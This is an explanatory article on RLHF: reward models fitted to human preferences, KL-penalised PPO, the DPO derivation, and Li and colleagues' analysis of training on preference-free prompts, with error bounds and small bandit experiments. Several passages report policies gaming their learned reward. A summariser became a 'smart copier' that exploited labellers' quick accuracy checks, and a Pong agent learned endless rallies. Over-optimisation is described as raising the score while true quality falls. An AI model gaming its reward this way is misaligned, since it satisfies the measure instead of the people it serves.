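# Policy-Generated Responses and Preference-Free Prompts in RLHF: How Unlabelled Data Lets a Learned Reward Model Generalise

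## 2017 to 2022: how RLHF came to train on data without preference labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Developers use it mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and mainly for goals that are hard to define precisely, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and fit a second model to those preferences. Finally, they have the first model write new text, score it with the second model, and adjust the first model to write high-scoring text more often. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, alongside others such as imitation of example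 answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

The input to a language model is the *prompt*, and the text it produces is the *response*. The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ given a prompt $x$. *Preference data* consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the better one. The *reward model*, the second model in Lambert's account, takes any prompt and any response and returns a number.

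A person has to read a response to judge it, but a reward model can score any response, including millions that nobody will ever read. In the last of the three steps, the policy learns almost entirely from such unread responses. Researchers first used this arrangement to save human labour in work on video games and simulated robots.

### Games and simulated robots, 2017

Researchers tried to train agents on human ratings before the term RLHF existed. Lambert traces these attempts to TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions and a reward model learned from the scores. In some other early systems, the agent learned only during episodes in which a human trainer gave feedback. This was impractical for agents built on deep neural networks, which needed thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game.

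*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which most of the training runs without a person. Three processes ran at once. In the first, the agent played, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updated its policy to increase the reward predicted by a reward model. In the second, a program took pairs of one- to two-second clips from the play and showed them to a contractor, who picked the clip in which better things happened. The third kept refitting the reward model to the contractors' choices. A typical choice took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

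Christiano and colleagues report that people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. In the Atari experiments, contractors answered 5,500 queries per game, each comparing two 25-timestep clips, for a total of 275,000 timesteps of labelled play. The agent trained for 50 million timesteps, so people saw at most 0.55% of its play, and the reward model alone supplied the training signal for the rest.

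On the simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward function. The Atari results were more mixed. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. On the driving game Enduro, however, it beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because contractors rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

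The scheme also depended on when the labels were collected. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, performance dropped badly. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. Its behaviour had moved away from the clips used to train the reward model, and the model had captured only part of the true reward. Even in this early work, unlabelled experience was useful only as long as the reward model scored it accurately.

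### From choices to scores

A contractor's choice is a single bit, and reinforcement learning needs a number. Christiano and colleagues bridged the two with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that almost all later RLHF work shares. In its language-model form, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2),$$

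where $s_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $s_2 = r(x,y_2)$ are the scores that the reward model $r$ gives the two responses, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose a reward model gives one summary a score of 1.2 and another a score of 0.7. The gap is 0.5, so the model predicts that a person will pick the first summary $\sigma(0.5) = 1/(1 + e^{-0.5}) \approx 62\%$ of the time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found a gap of about this size in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They had discarded some human-written summaries as too short, too long or otherwise unsuitable, and their reward model later scored these more than 0.5 lower on average. They describe that as a factor of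 about 1.6, the ratio of 62 to 38.

To fit the reward model, developers look for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. Write $y_w$ for the response a person preferred, $y_l$ for the one they passed over, and $D$ for the preference data. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

In the example, if the person picked the summary with the higher score, that pair adds $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$ to the loss. If they picked the other one, it adds $-\log 0.38 \approx 0.97$. Training pushes the scores apart where people's choices are consistent and keeps them close where people disagree. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so developers fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries average zero.

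*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a test of whether the scores behave like log-odds. The researchers sorted pairs of responses from a test set by the gap in score, $\Delta$, and counted how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response. For a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, this frequency followed the curve $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ very closely. A model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. The researchers conclude that the fit is good at least for text like the training set, but a policy's text drifts away from that set during training.

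### Pretrained language models, 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model that already wrote fluent English. They trained it to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four responses. The policy then trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses and uses their scores to shift probability towards the better ones in small steps.

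The style tasks used 5,000 human comparisons and 2 million training episodes, where an episode is one prompt and one response. Each comparison covered four responses, so people judged at most 20,000 responses, about 1% of the number the reward model scored. People preferred the trained policy's text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation used 60,000 comparisons, and the policy became what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. They suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model learned from those comparisons to reward copying, and did so across millions of responses.

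A fluent model can also lose its fluency when an optimiser chases a score. Ziegler and colleagues therefore charged the policy for moving away from the model it started from, an idea they took from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that starting model, the reference policy, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

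The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different.

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied. It also keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model is valid, which delays over-optimisation, when the score still rises but true quality falls. In the style tasks, the penalty also helped define the goal, because labellers judged only style while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

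Even so, at the usual settings the penalty lets the policy move far from its starting point. For the policy that maximises the objective exactly, a score gap of $\Delta$ between two responses multiplies their relative odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With the $\beta = 0.05$ that Stiennon and colleagues used, a gap of 0.5, equivalent to a 62 to 38 preference, multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A finite training run may not get that far, but it pushes in the same direction, turning modest differences in score into large differences in behaviour whether or not the scores are right.

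The objective also contains no preference labels, which matters more for what follows. The prompts come from some collection $\mathcal{D}$, the policy generates the responses, and $r$ is defined for every prompt-response pair. Human preferences enter only through the fitted function $r$, and the objective doesn't require $\mathcal{D}$ to be the prompts that labellers saw.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested how well a fitted reward model can replace the source of its labels. They used a sentiment classifier in place of the human labeller so that they knew the true reward. Policies trained on a reward model fitted to 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's choices did nearly as well as a policy trained directly on the classifier. With human labellers, the result depended on the task. For style, a reward model fitted only to the original model's text worked as well as one that received fresh labels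 throughout training. For Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time.

### Summaries of posts that nobody labelled, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and more careful labelling. They stopped collecting labels continuously and alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labellers and retraining on everything collected so far. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons.

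Stiennon and colleagues then trained the policy on many more posts than they had labelled. Their supervised baseline, a model that imitates human summaries, could use only the 123,169 posts left after filtering for usable summaries. Reinforcement learning needs only a post to respond to, so they ran it on the larger set of 287,790 posts from before that filter, holding out about 5% for validation. Even if every comparison had concerned a different post, at least three quarters of the roughly 273,000 training posts would have had no label. In 1 million episodes, the policy wrote between three and four summaries per post on average, and the reward model scored each one.

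People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The policies trained on human feedback gained part of this advantage by writing longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their preference rates by about five percentage points. The comparison does not show how much the unlabelled posts contributed, because the baselines had neither the human comparisons nor the extra posts, and the reinforcement learning runs all used the same large set of posts.

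Stiennon and colleagues had some independent evidence that the reward model was reliable on unfamiliar prompts. They tested it on summaries of news articles, which it had not been trained on. Their larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%).

### InstructGPT, 2022

InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, made preference-free prompts an explicit part of its training method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three separate sets of prompts. The first step, supervised training, used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. Reward model training used another 33,207, and labellers ranked four to nine responses to each. PPO used a third set of 31,144 prompts, which customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface, "without any human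 labels".

At least 4,560 of the 31,144 PPO prompts must have been outside the reward model's training set, because customers wrote all of the PPO prompts but only 26,584 of the reward model's training prompts. The true number may be much higher, but Ouyang and colleagues do not state how much the two sets overlap, so not all 31,144 were necessarily new to the reward model.

The balance between labelled and unlabelled text had also shifted since 2017. InstructGPT's PPO training ran for 256,000 episodes, or about eight responses per prompt. Labellers had ranked four to nine responses on each of 33,207 prompts, or between 133,000 and 299,000 responses in total. People and the reward model therefore judged similar amounts of text, whereas people had judged less than one in a hundred of the Atari agents' timesteps. Saving labour cannot have been the method's only attraction by then. Labellers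 preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of plain GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. As with the summaries, this result measures the effect of the whole training method, so how much the unlabelled prompts contributed is unknown.

### Three sources of training data

By 2022, a developer with preference data could train a policy on three kinds of text. In *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Li, Xu and Yu (2023) described training on each as a variant of one objective, differing only in where the prompts and responses come from. They use terms from contextual bandits, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the learner sees a state, takes one action, receives a reward and stops. The prompt is the state and the response is the action.

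| Training data | What people supplied | Who wrote the responses | What the reward model supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | The prompt, and a choice between these two responses | Earlier models, sometimes people | Nothing, if the policy trains on the choices directly |
| The policy's own responses to labelled prompts | The prompt, and a choice between two *other* responses to it | The policy, during training | A score for every response |
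| The policy's responses to preference-free prompts | The prompt only | The policy, during training | A score for every response, with no human choice on that prompt to go by |

A policy can train on the labelled pairs alone, as in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that needs no separate reward model. Li and colleagues call the approach that samples fresh responses to the labelled prompts reward-model-based policy optimisation (RMB-PO), and use RMB-PO+ when the prompts are also preference-free. They call all data beyond the labelled pairs, both fresh responses and new prompts, *out-of-preference data*.

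New prompts are easy to get. Li and colleagues point to a public collection of a million prompts from real users, none with a preference label. They add that developers usually have at least as many preference-free prompts as labelled ones. They cite InstructGPT as an example, but its PPO set was slightly smaller than its reward-model set. The 2020 summarisation work fits their description better.

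The reward model has to generalise differently for the two kinds of out-of-preference data. When the policy writes a new response to a labelled prompt, the reward model has to rank one more answer to a question for which its training data already includes a human choice. For a preference-free prompt, it has to apply what it learned about people's preferences to a new question. The early projects did not separate the two. PPO on a large pool of prompts involves both at once, and the published comparisons were between the full recipe and models trained without any preference data. These comparisons show that RLHF works, but not whether a policy trained only on the labelled pairs would have done as well.

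Between rounds of labelling, the reward model is a fixed function. Its scores depend on the choices people have already made, the network it started from, and how developers fitted it. A new prompt gives a little information about what users ask for, but neither new prompts nor new responses add human judgements about what users like. This raises the question of what the extra data can teach the policy if people label nothing new.

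## 2023: what is lost when a policy trains only on labelled pairs

One way to find out what the extra data contribute is to train without them, as DPO does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) fits the policy directly to the labelled pairs, without sampling any responses during training. It starts from the same KL-penalised objective as Ziegler and colleagues, so DPO and PPO have the same target policy but optimise for it differently.

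### The derivation of DPO

Take a single prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. The policy has to assign a probability to every possible response so as to maximise the expected reward minus the KL penalty. Dividing that objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

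The two terms would merge into a single log ratio if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ were a probability distribution over responses. In general it doesn't sum to one, so Rafailov and colleagues divide it by its sum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The normaliser $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy, but not on $\pi$. The KL divergence is smallest when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

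This formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is the *implicit reward*. Any policy assigns each response an implicit reward, which is positive if the response is more likely than under the reference policy and negative if it is less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is twice as likely as under the reference policy has an implicit reward of $0.1 \times \log 2 \approx 0.07$.

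The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

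Training a policy directly on labelled pairs is the same classification problem as fitting a reward model, with the policy's own log ratios as the scores. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint remains only implicitly, through the reference policy in those ratios.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a weight that depends on how wrong the current ranking is. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and rises to 0.88 when it is lower by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

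The formula for $\pi^*$ assumes that the policy can take any distribution at each prompt, independently of the other prompts. Preference data determine a reward function only up to a constant for each prompt, because adding some $f(x)$ to all the scores for prompt $x$ changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, apart from that constant, every reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, provided the reference policy gives every response a non-zero probability. So in principle DPO can represent everything that a reward model can, and any loss has to come from the data it trains on.

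### What the labelled pairs leave open

The DPO loss is an average over labelled pairs. It contains no policy-generated responses and no term for a prompt without a label.

Suppose a labelled prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 1$. Labellers compared A with B, and 73% chose A. The loss is smallest when the implicit reward of A is 1 higher than that of B, since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If the policy has a separate logit (an adjustable log-scale weight) for each response, training raises A's by 0.5, lowers B's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged. The probabilities of A, B and C become about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31.

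Suppose a reward model, fitted to this prompt and many others, scores C at 2, A at 1 and B at 0. A policy trained against those scores would choose C about 67% of the time. DPO leaves C slightly less likely than at the start, because no labeller compared it with anything. In a real language model the responses share parameters, so training on A and B also changes the probability of C, but whether it rises or falls depends on how the network generalises.

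Rafailov and colleagues' experiments gave little sign that training only on labelled pairs did harm. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat the human-written references about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, although PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts. The researchers then tested both policies on news articles, which neither had trained on. With both at the least random sampling setting, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%. The researchers call this initial evidence that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO without the unlabelled prompts. They leave open whether a DPO policy could label its own responses to new prompts and learn from those, which became an important question later.

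These numbers don't cleanly test the extra data, because they also depend on how well PPO optimises the reward. In another experiment, on writing positive film reviews, a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the true reward itself. An error in the reward can't explain that result, so the most likely cause is poor optimisation. If PPO also optimised poorly on the summaries, it could have lost there even if its extra prompts helped.

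### RMB-PO and RMB-PO+

Li and colleagues replied to DPO in December 2023 and revised their paper in February 2024. They begin with the quantity that a developer would like to maximise,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $r$ is the true reward. Nobody can compute this. The developer doesn't know $r$, has only a sample of prompts from $\rho$, and can't sum over every response. Li and colleagues treat each training method as a way of approximating $J$ from limited data, and ask where the approximation goes wrong.

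Write $\hat r$ for the reward model fitted to $n$ labelled pairs. RMB-PO uses the prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from those pairs:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{RMB-PO}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[\hat r(x_i,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)\Big\}.$$

RMB-PO+ replaces them with $m$ preference-free prompts $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_m$:

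$$\hat\pi_{\text{RMB-PO+}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde x_j)}\big[\hat r(\tilde x_j,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde x_j)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid \tilde x_j)\big)\Big\}.$$

The reward model is the same in both, so RMB-PO+ needs more computation but no more human labels.

A small example shows the effect of adding a new prompt. Suppose the reward model has learned from the labelled prompts that people like some feature, such as a worked example in an explanation. A new prompt has two possible responses, and the reward model gives the one with the feature a score of 1 and the other 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 1$. To make the contrast as sharp as possible, let the policy have separate parameters for every prompt, so nothing it learns on one prompt carries over to another.

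Under DPO, the new prompt doesn't appear in the loss, its parameters receive no gradient, and the policy stays at 0.5. Under RMB-PO+, the policy moves to the optimum from the formula above:

$$\pi(\text{feature} \mid x) = \frac{0.5\,e^{1}}{0.5\,e^{1} + 0.5\,e^{0}} = \frac{e}{e+1} \approx 0.73.$$

If people do like the feature on this prompt, and the true rewards are also 1 and 0, the expected true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.73. This gain requires no new labels, because the reward model already held the information and training on the new prompt transferred it to the policy.

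But the feature may be wrong for this prompt, for example because the user asked for a one-line answer. The true rewards may then be 0 with the feature and 1 without it. The reward model's scores are the same as before, so the policy still raises the probability of the response with the feature to 0.73, and the expected true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.27. DPO does better here because it leaves the policy unchanged, which keeps the expected true reward at 0.5.

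### Three errors and a bound

Li and colleagues divide the gap between $J$ and its approximations into three errors.

- **Reward error**, $\varepsilon_r$, is the largest difference between $\hat r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y)$ over all prompts and responses. It comes mainly from the limited number of human labels.
- **Prompt error**, $\varepsilon_s$, comes from averaging over a finite sample of prompts in place of the whole distribution $\rho$. (The subscript stands for "state".)
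- **Response error**, $\varepsilon_a$, comes from averaging over a few stored responses in place of everything the policy might write. (The subscript stands for "action".)

RMB-PO reduces the response error because the policy can generate as many responses per prompt as compute allows. RMB-PO+ also reduces the prompt error. In Li and colleagues' setting, the set of responses is small and finite, so they can compute the average over responses exactly, which eliminates the response error. With a language model, some response error remains, but sampling more responses reduces it.

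Their Proposition 1 turns this into a bound on the optimality gap, the true expected reward of the best policy $\pi^*$ minus that of the learned policy $\hat\pi$. (From here on $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises $J$, with no KL penalty.) For training with a reward model,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s,$$

and for a "reward-model-free" method that relies on the stored responses,

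$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_a.$$

The proof is short. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the quantity that the first method really maximises when $\beta = 0$: the average of $\hat r$ over the sampled prompts and the policy's own responses. Going from $J$ to $\hat J$ takes two replacements. Replacing $r$ with $\hat r$ changes the value by at most $\varepsilon_r$, and replacing $\rho$ with the sample changes it by at most $\varepsilon_s$. So for every policy, $J$ and $\hat J$ differ by at most $\varepsilon_r + \varepsilon_s$. Now split the optimality gap into three parts:

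$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)}_{\le\, \varepsilon_r + \varepsilon_s} \;+\; \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\le\, 0} \;+\; \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\le\, \varepsilon_r + \varepsilon_s}.$$

The middle part can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. The outer parts give the factor of 2, because in the worst case the approximation underrates the best policy by the full error and overrates the learned policy by the same amount. A method that also approximates the average over responses adds another $\varepsilon_a$ to each of these two errors.

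Preference-free prompts reduce only the prompt error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of these prompts, as the error of any sample average does. This factor is 0.14 for 50 prompts, 0.045 for 500 and 0.0045 for 50,000. Each tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many prompts.

The bound also includes a factor for the complexity of the policy class. The proof requires the sample average to be accurate for every policy at once, including whichever one training picks, and a richer class is more likely to contain a policy that fits the quirks of the sample. For scores between 0 and 1 and a class of only 1,000 policies, the standard concentration bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each policy) multiplies the figures above by about 2.3 at 95% confidence, giving 0.33, 0.10 and 0.010. For a neural network, the factor is hard to calculate and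 may be much larger.

Suppose the reward error is 0.1, still leaving that factor out. The bound for reward-model training is then 0.48 with 50 prompts, 0.29 with 500 and 0.21 with 50,000. The first 450 extra prompts lower the bound by more than the next 49,500 do, and adding prompts never brings it below 0.2. Going lower requires a better reward model, which normally means more labels.

### How much the bound proves

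The proposition is correct, but a smaller upper bound doesn't mean a smaller gap. In the two-response example with the true rewards reversed, the method with the larger bound does better, 0.5 against 0.27. This is consistent with the proposition. The reward error there is 1, so the bound on RMB-PO+ is at least 2, which is no use because the gap on that prompt can't exceed 1.

That example also shows the problem with using a worst-case reward error. One badly scored response to one unusual prompt is enough to make $\varepsilon_r$ large, even if the policy almost never writes that response. New prompts don't reduce $\varepsilon_r$, and they make the policy act on reward scores that nobody has checked. Preference data also determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so $\hat r$ could differ from $r$ by 5 on every response to some prompt and still lead to exactly the right policy.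 The error is therefore meaningful only after choosing the constants that make it smallest. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as basic and note that it measures error in the supremum norm, which is this worst-case error.

Setting $\beta$ to 0 takes the proof further from practice because it removes the KL penalty. The best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. In the reversed example, RMB-PO+ would choose the feature every time and earn a true reward of 0, compared with an expected 0.27 with the penalty. For DPO, the loss would equal $\log 2$ for every policy, so it would provide no training signal.

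So the second bound can't be about DPO. The "reward-model-free" objective that Li and colleagues analyse averages rewards over the stored responses, while the DPO loss, which they state separately, compares two log ratios. As printed, the reward term of the analysed objective doesn't contain the policy, though they presumably intend some weighting by the policy's probabilities. It is best to treat $\varepsilon_a$ as an analogy. DPO lacks information about responses that nobody labelled, such as response C, but it never estimates an average over responses, so it has no error of exactly this kind.

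Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) later analysed DPO itself in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and that the policy's log-probabilities are built from $d_P$ features in the same way. With $n$ labelled pairs and exact optimisation, the statistical part of the optimality gap is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO. They prove lower bounds as well as upper ones, so the comparison is more reliable than one between two upper bounds.

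Neither RLHF nor DPO always has the smaller error. If $d_R = d_P = d$, and ignoring constants, DPO's error is smaller once $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$. With the $\beta = 0.05$ that Stiennon and colleagues used, that means 400 labelled pairs per feature. RLHF has the smaller error when there are fewer pairs than features, which Nika and colleagues consider the usual situation for large language models. RLHF can also set $\beta$ to 0 to remove the error that comes from staying close to the reference policy, whereas DPO's error grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches 0. At the best $\beta$ for DPO, its error is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the comparison depends on whether the reward or the policy takes more features to describe.

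The RLHF policy in this analysis trains on prompts from the preference data, so any advantage it has doesn't come from new prompts. More labels don't always remove the reward error either. Nika and colleagues find that if no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, RLHF's bound contains an extra term that stays constant as $n$ grows.

Li and colleagues also support their case with a comparison from imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. Behavioural cloning raises the probability of the expert's recorded actions and, like DPO, trains only on the dataset. Adversarial imitation learning lets the agent act for itself and trains it to visit the same situations as the expert, including ones missing from the recordings. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated hopping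 robot on one demonstration of 1,000 steps. Cloning fell short of the expert's total reward by 2,543 points, and the adversarial method by 33. Their explanation depends on there being many steps. An early wrong move leads to a fall, and because the expert never falls, the later steps show what the agent should have done earlier. A prompt with a single response has no later steps. Xu and colleagues show that in one-step problems the advantage disappears, and the adversarial method can choose wrongly even in situations the expert demonstrated. The analogy makes the benefit of out-of-preference data plausible, but the mechanism doesn't carry over to the bandit setting that Li and colleagues use.

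The two-response example depends mainly on the assumption that the policy has separate parameters for every prompt. Suppose instead that it has a single parameter for the feature, shared across all prompts. Fitting DPO to the labelled pairs is then the same calculation as fitting the reward model and gives the same weight. The policy gives the feature a probability of 0.73 on the new prompt without training on it. RMB-PO+ adds nothing, although its bound still improves with every prompt. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) describes a similar general result, that RLHF and DPO perform equally well when the classes of reward models and policies match exactly. Language models lie between these extremes. A policy carries over some of what it learns on labelled prompts, so new prompts can help only with what it fails to carry over and the reward model gets right.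 Li and colleagues report a benefit from out-of-preference data in small synthetic problems, even when the policy and the reward model share the same features.

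## Late 2023: small synthetic experiments that separate the two kinds of extra data

Testing whether out-of-preference data improve a policy requires knowing the policy's true reward, which nobody knows for a language model. Li and colleagues therefore ran their experiments on contextual bandits, small problems in which they wrote the reward function themselves.

### Measuring true reward in a bandit

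*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) gives an example of the problem. A news site shows each visitor one article from a pool and receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The visitor is the context and the articles are the actions. The site has no record of whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article.

In RLHF, the prompt is the context and the whole response is the action, but the feedback differs from the news site's. The site gets a reward for each article it shows, while the learner in Li and colleagues' experiments is given only the winner of each comparison between two actions.

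The experimenter writes down a reward formula, uses it to generate the preference labels, hides it from the learner, and then uses it to grade the final policy. With four or ten possible actions, the expected reward on a prompt is a short sum of each action's probability times its reward. Li and colleagues averaged this over 5,000 sampled prompts and subtracted the result from the best achievable value to get the optimality gap. The earlier experiments that used a sentiment classifier as the true reward took a similar approach, but nobody could compute the best policy's score there because there are too many possible film reviews to list.

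In all the experiments, the reference policy is uniform over actions, and a uniform policy also picked the actions for the labelled comparisons. The KL penalty is weak ($\beta = 0.01$), so a difference of 0.05 in score multiplies the odds between two actions by $e^5 \approx 148$, and a fully trained policy almost always takes the action the reward model ranks first. During policy training, Li and colleagues averaged exactly over all the actions rather than sampling them. They averaged the results of each experiment over 10 random seeds, which hides how bad the results can be with an unlucky set of labels.

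### The linear task

In the linear task a prompt is a number $s$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and there are four actions, $a = 0, 1, 2, 3$. The true reward is

$$r(s,a) = (a+1)\cos(\pi s) + \frac{2}{a+1}\sin(\pi s),$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14 and not a policy. The reward model knows the two features, $(a+1)\cos(\pi s)$ and $\sin(\pi s)/(a+1)$, and has to learn only their weights, which are truly 1 and 2. Some values show how the best action depends on the prompt:

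| Prompt $s$ | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.98 | 2.21 | 2.82 | **3.53** |
| 0.352 | **2.24** | 1.79 | 1.94 | **2.24** |
| 0.5 | **2.00** | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | **0.37** | −1.03 | −2.04 | −2.94 |

Actions 1 and 2 are never best. With $k = a+1$, the reward is $k\cos(\pi s) + 2\sin(\pi s)/k$. Its second derivative in $k$ is $4\sin(\pi s)/k^3$, which is positive for every prompt strictly between 0 and 1, so the reward is convex in $k$ and has its maximum at action 0 or action 3. Action 3 is better when $4\cos(\pi s) + \tfrac12\sin(\pi s)$ exceeds $\cos(\pi s) + 2\sin(\pi s)$. For $s$ below 0.5, that means $\tan(\pi s) < 2$, or $s < 0.352$. Above 0.352, action 0 is best, so the task is to find this one switching point.

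Li and colleagues gave the learner 20 labelled pairs, and gave RMB-PO+ another 200 prompts without labels. The reward model agreed with 60% to 80% of its training labels. Most of the disagreement comes from noise in the labels. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, even the true reward function would agree with only about 74% of them, averaged over prompts and pairs of different actions. Near the switching point, labels comparing actions 0 and 3 would favour each action about half the time.

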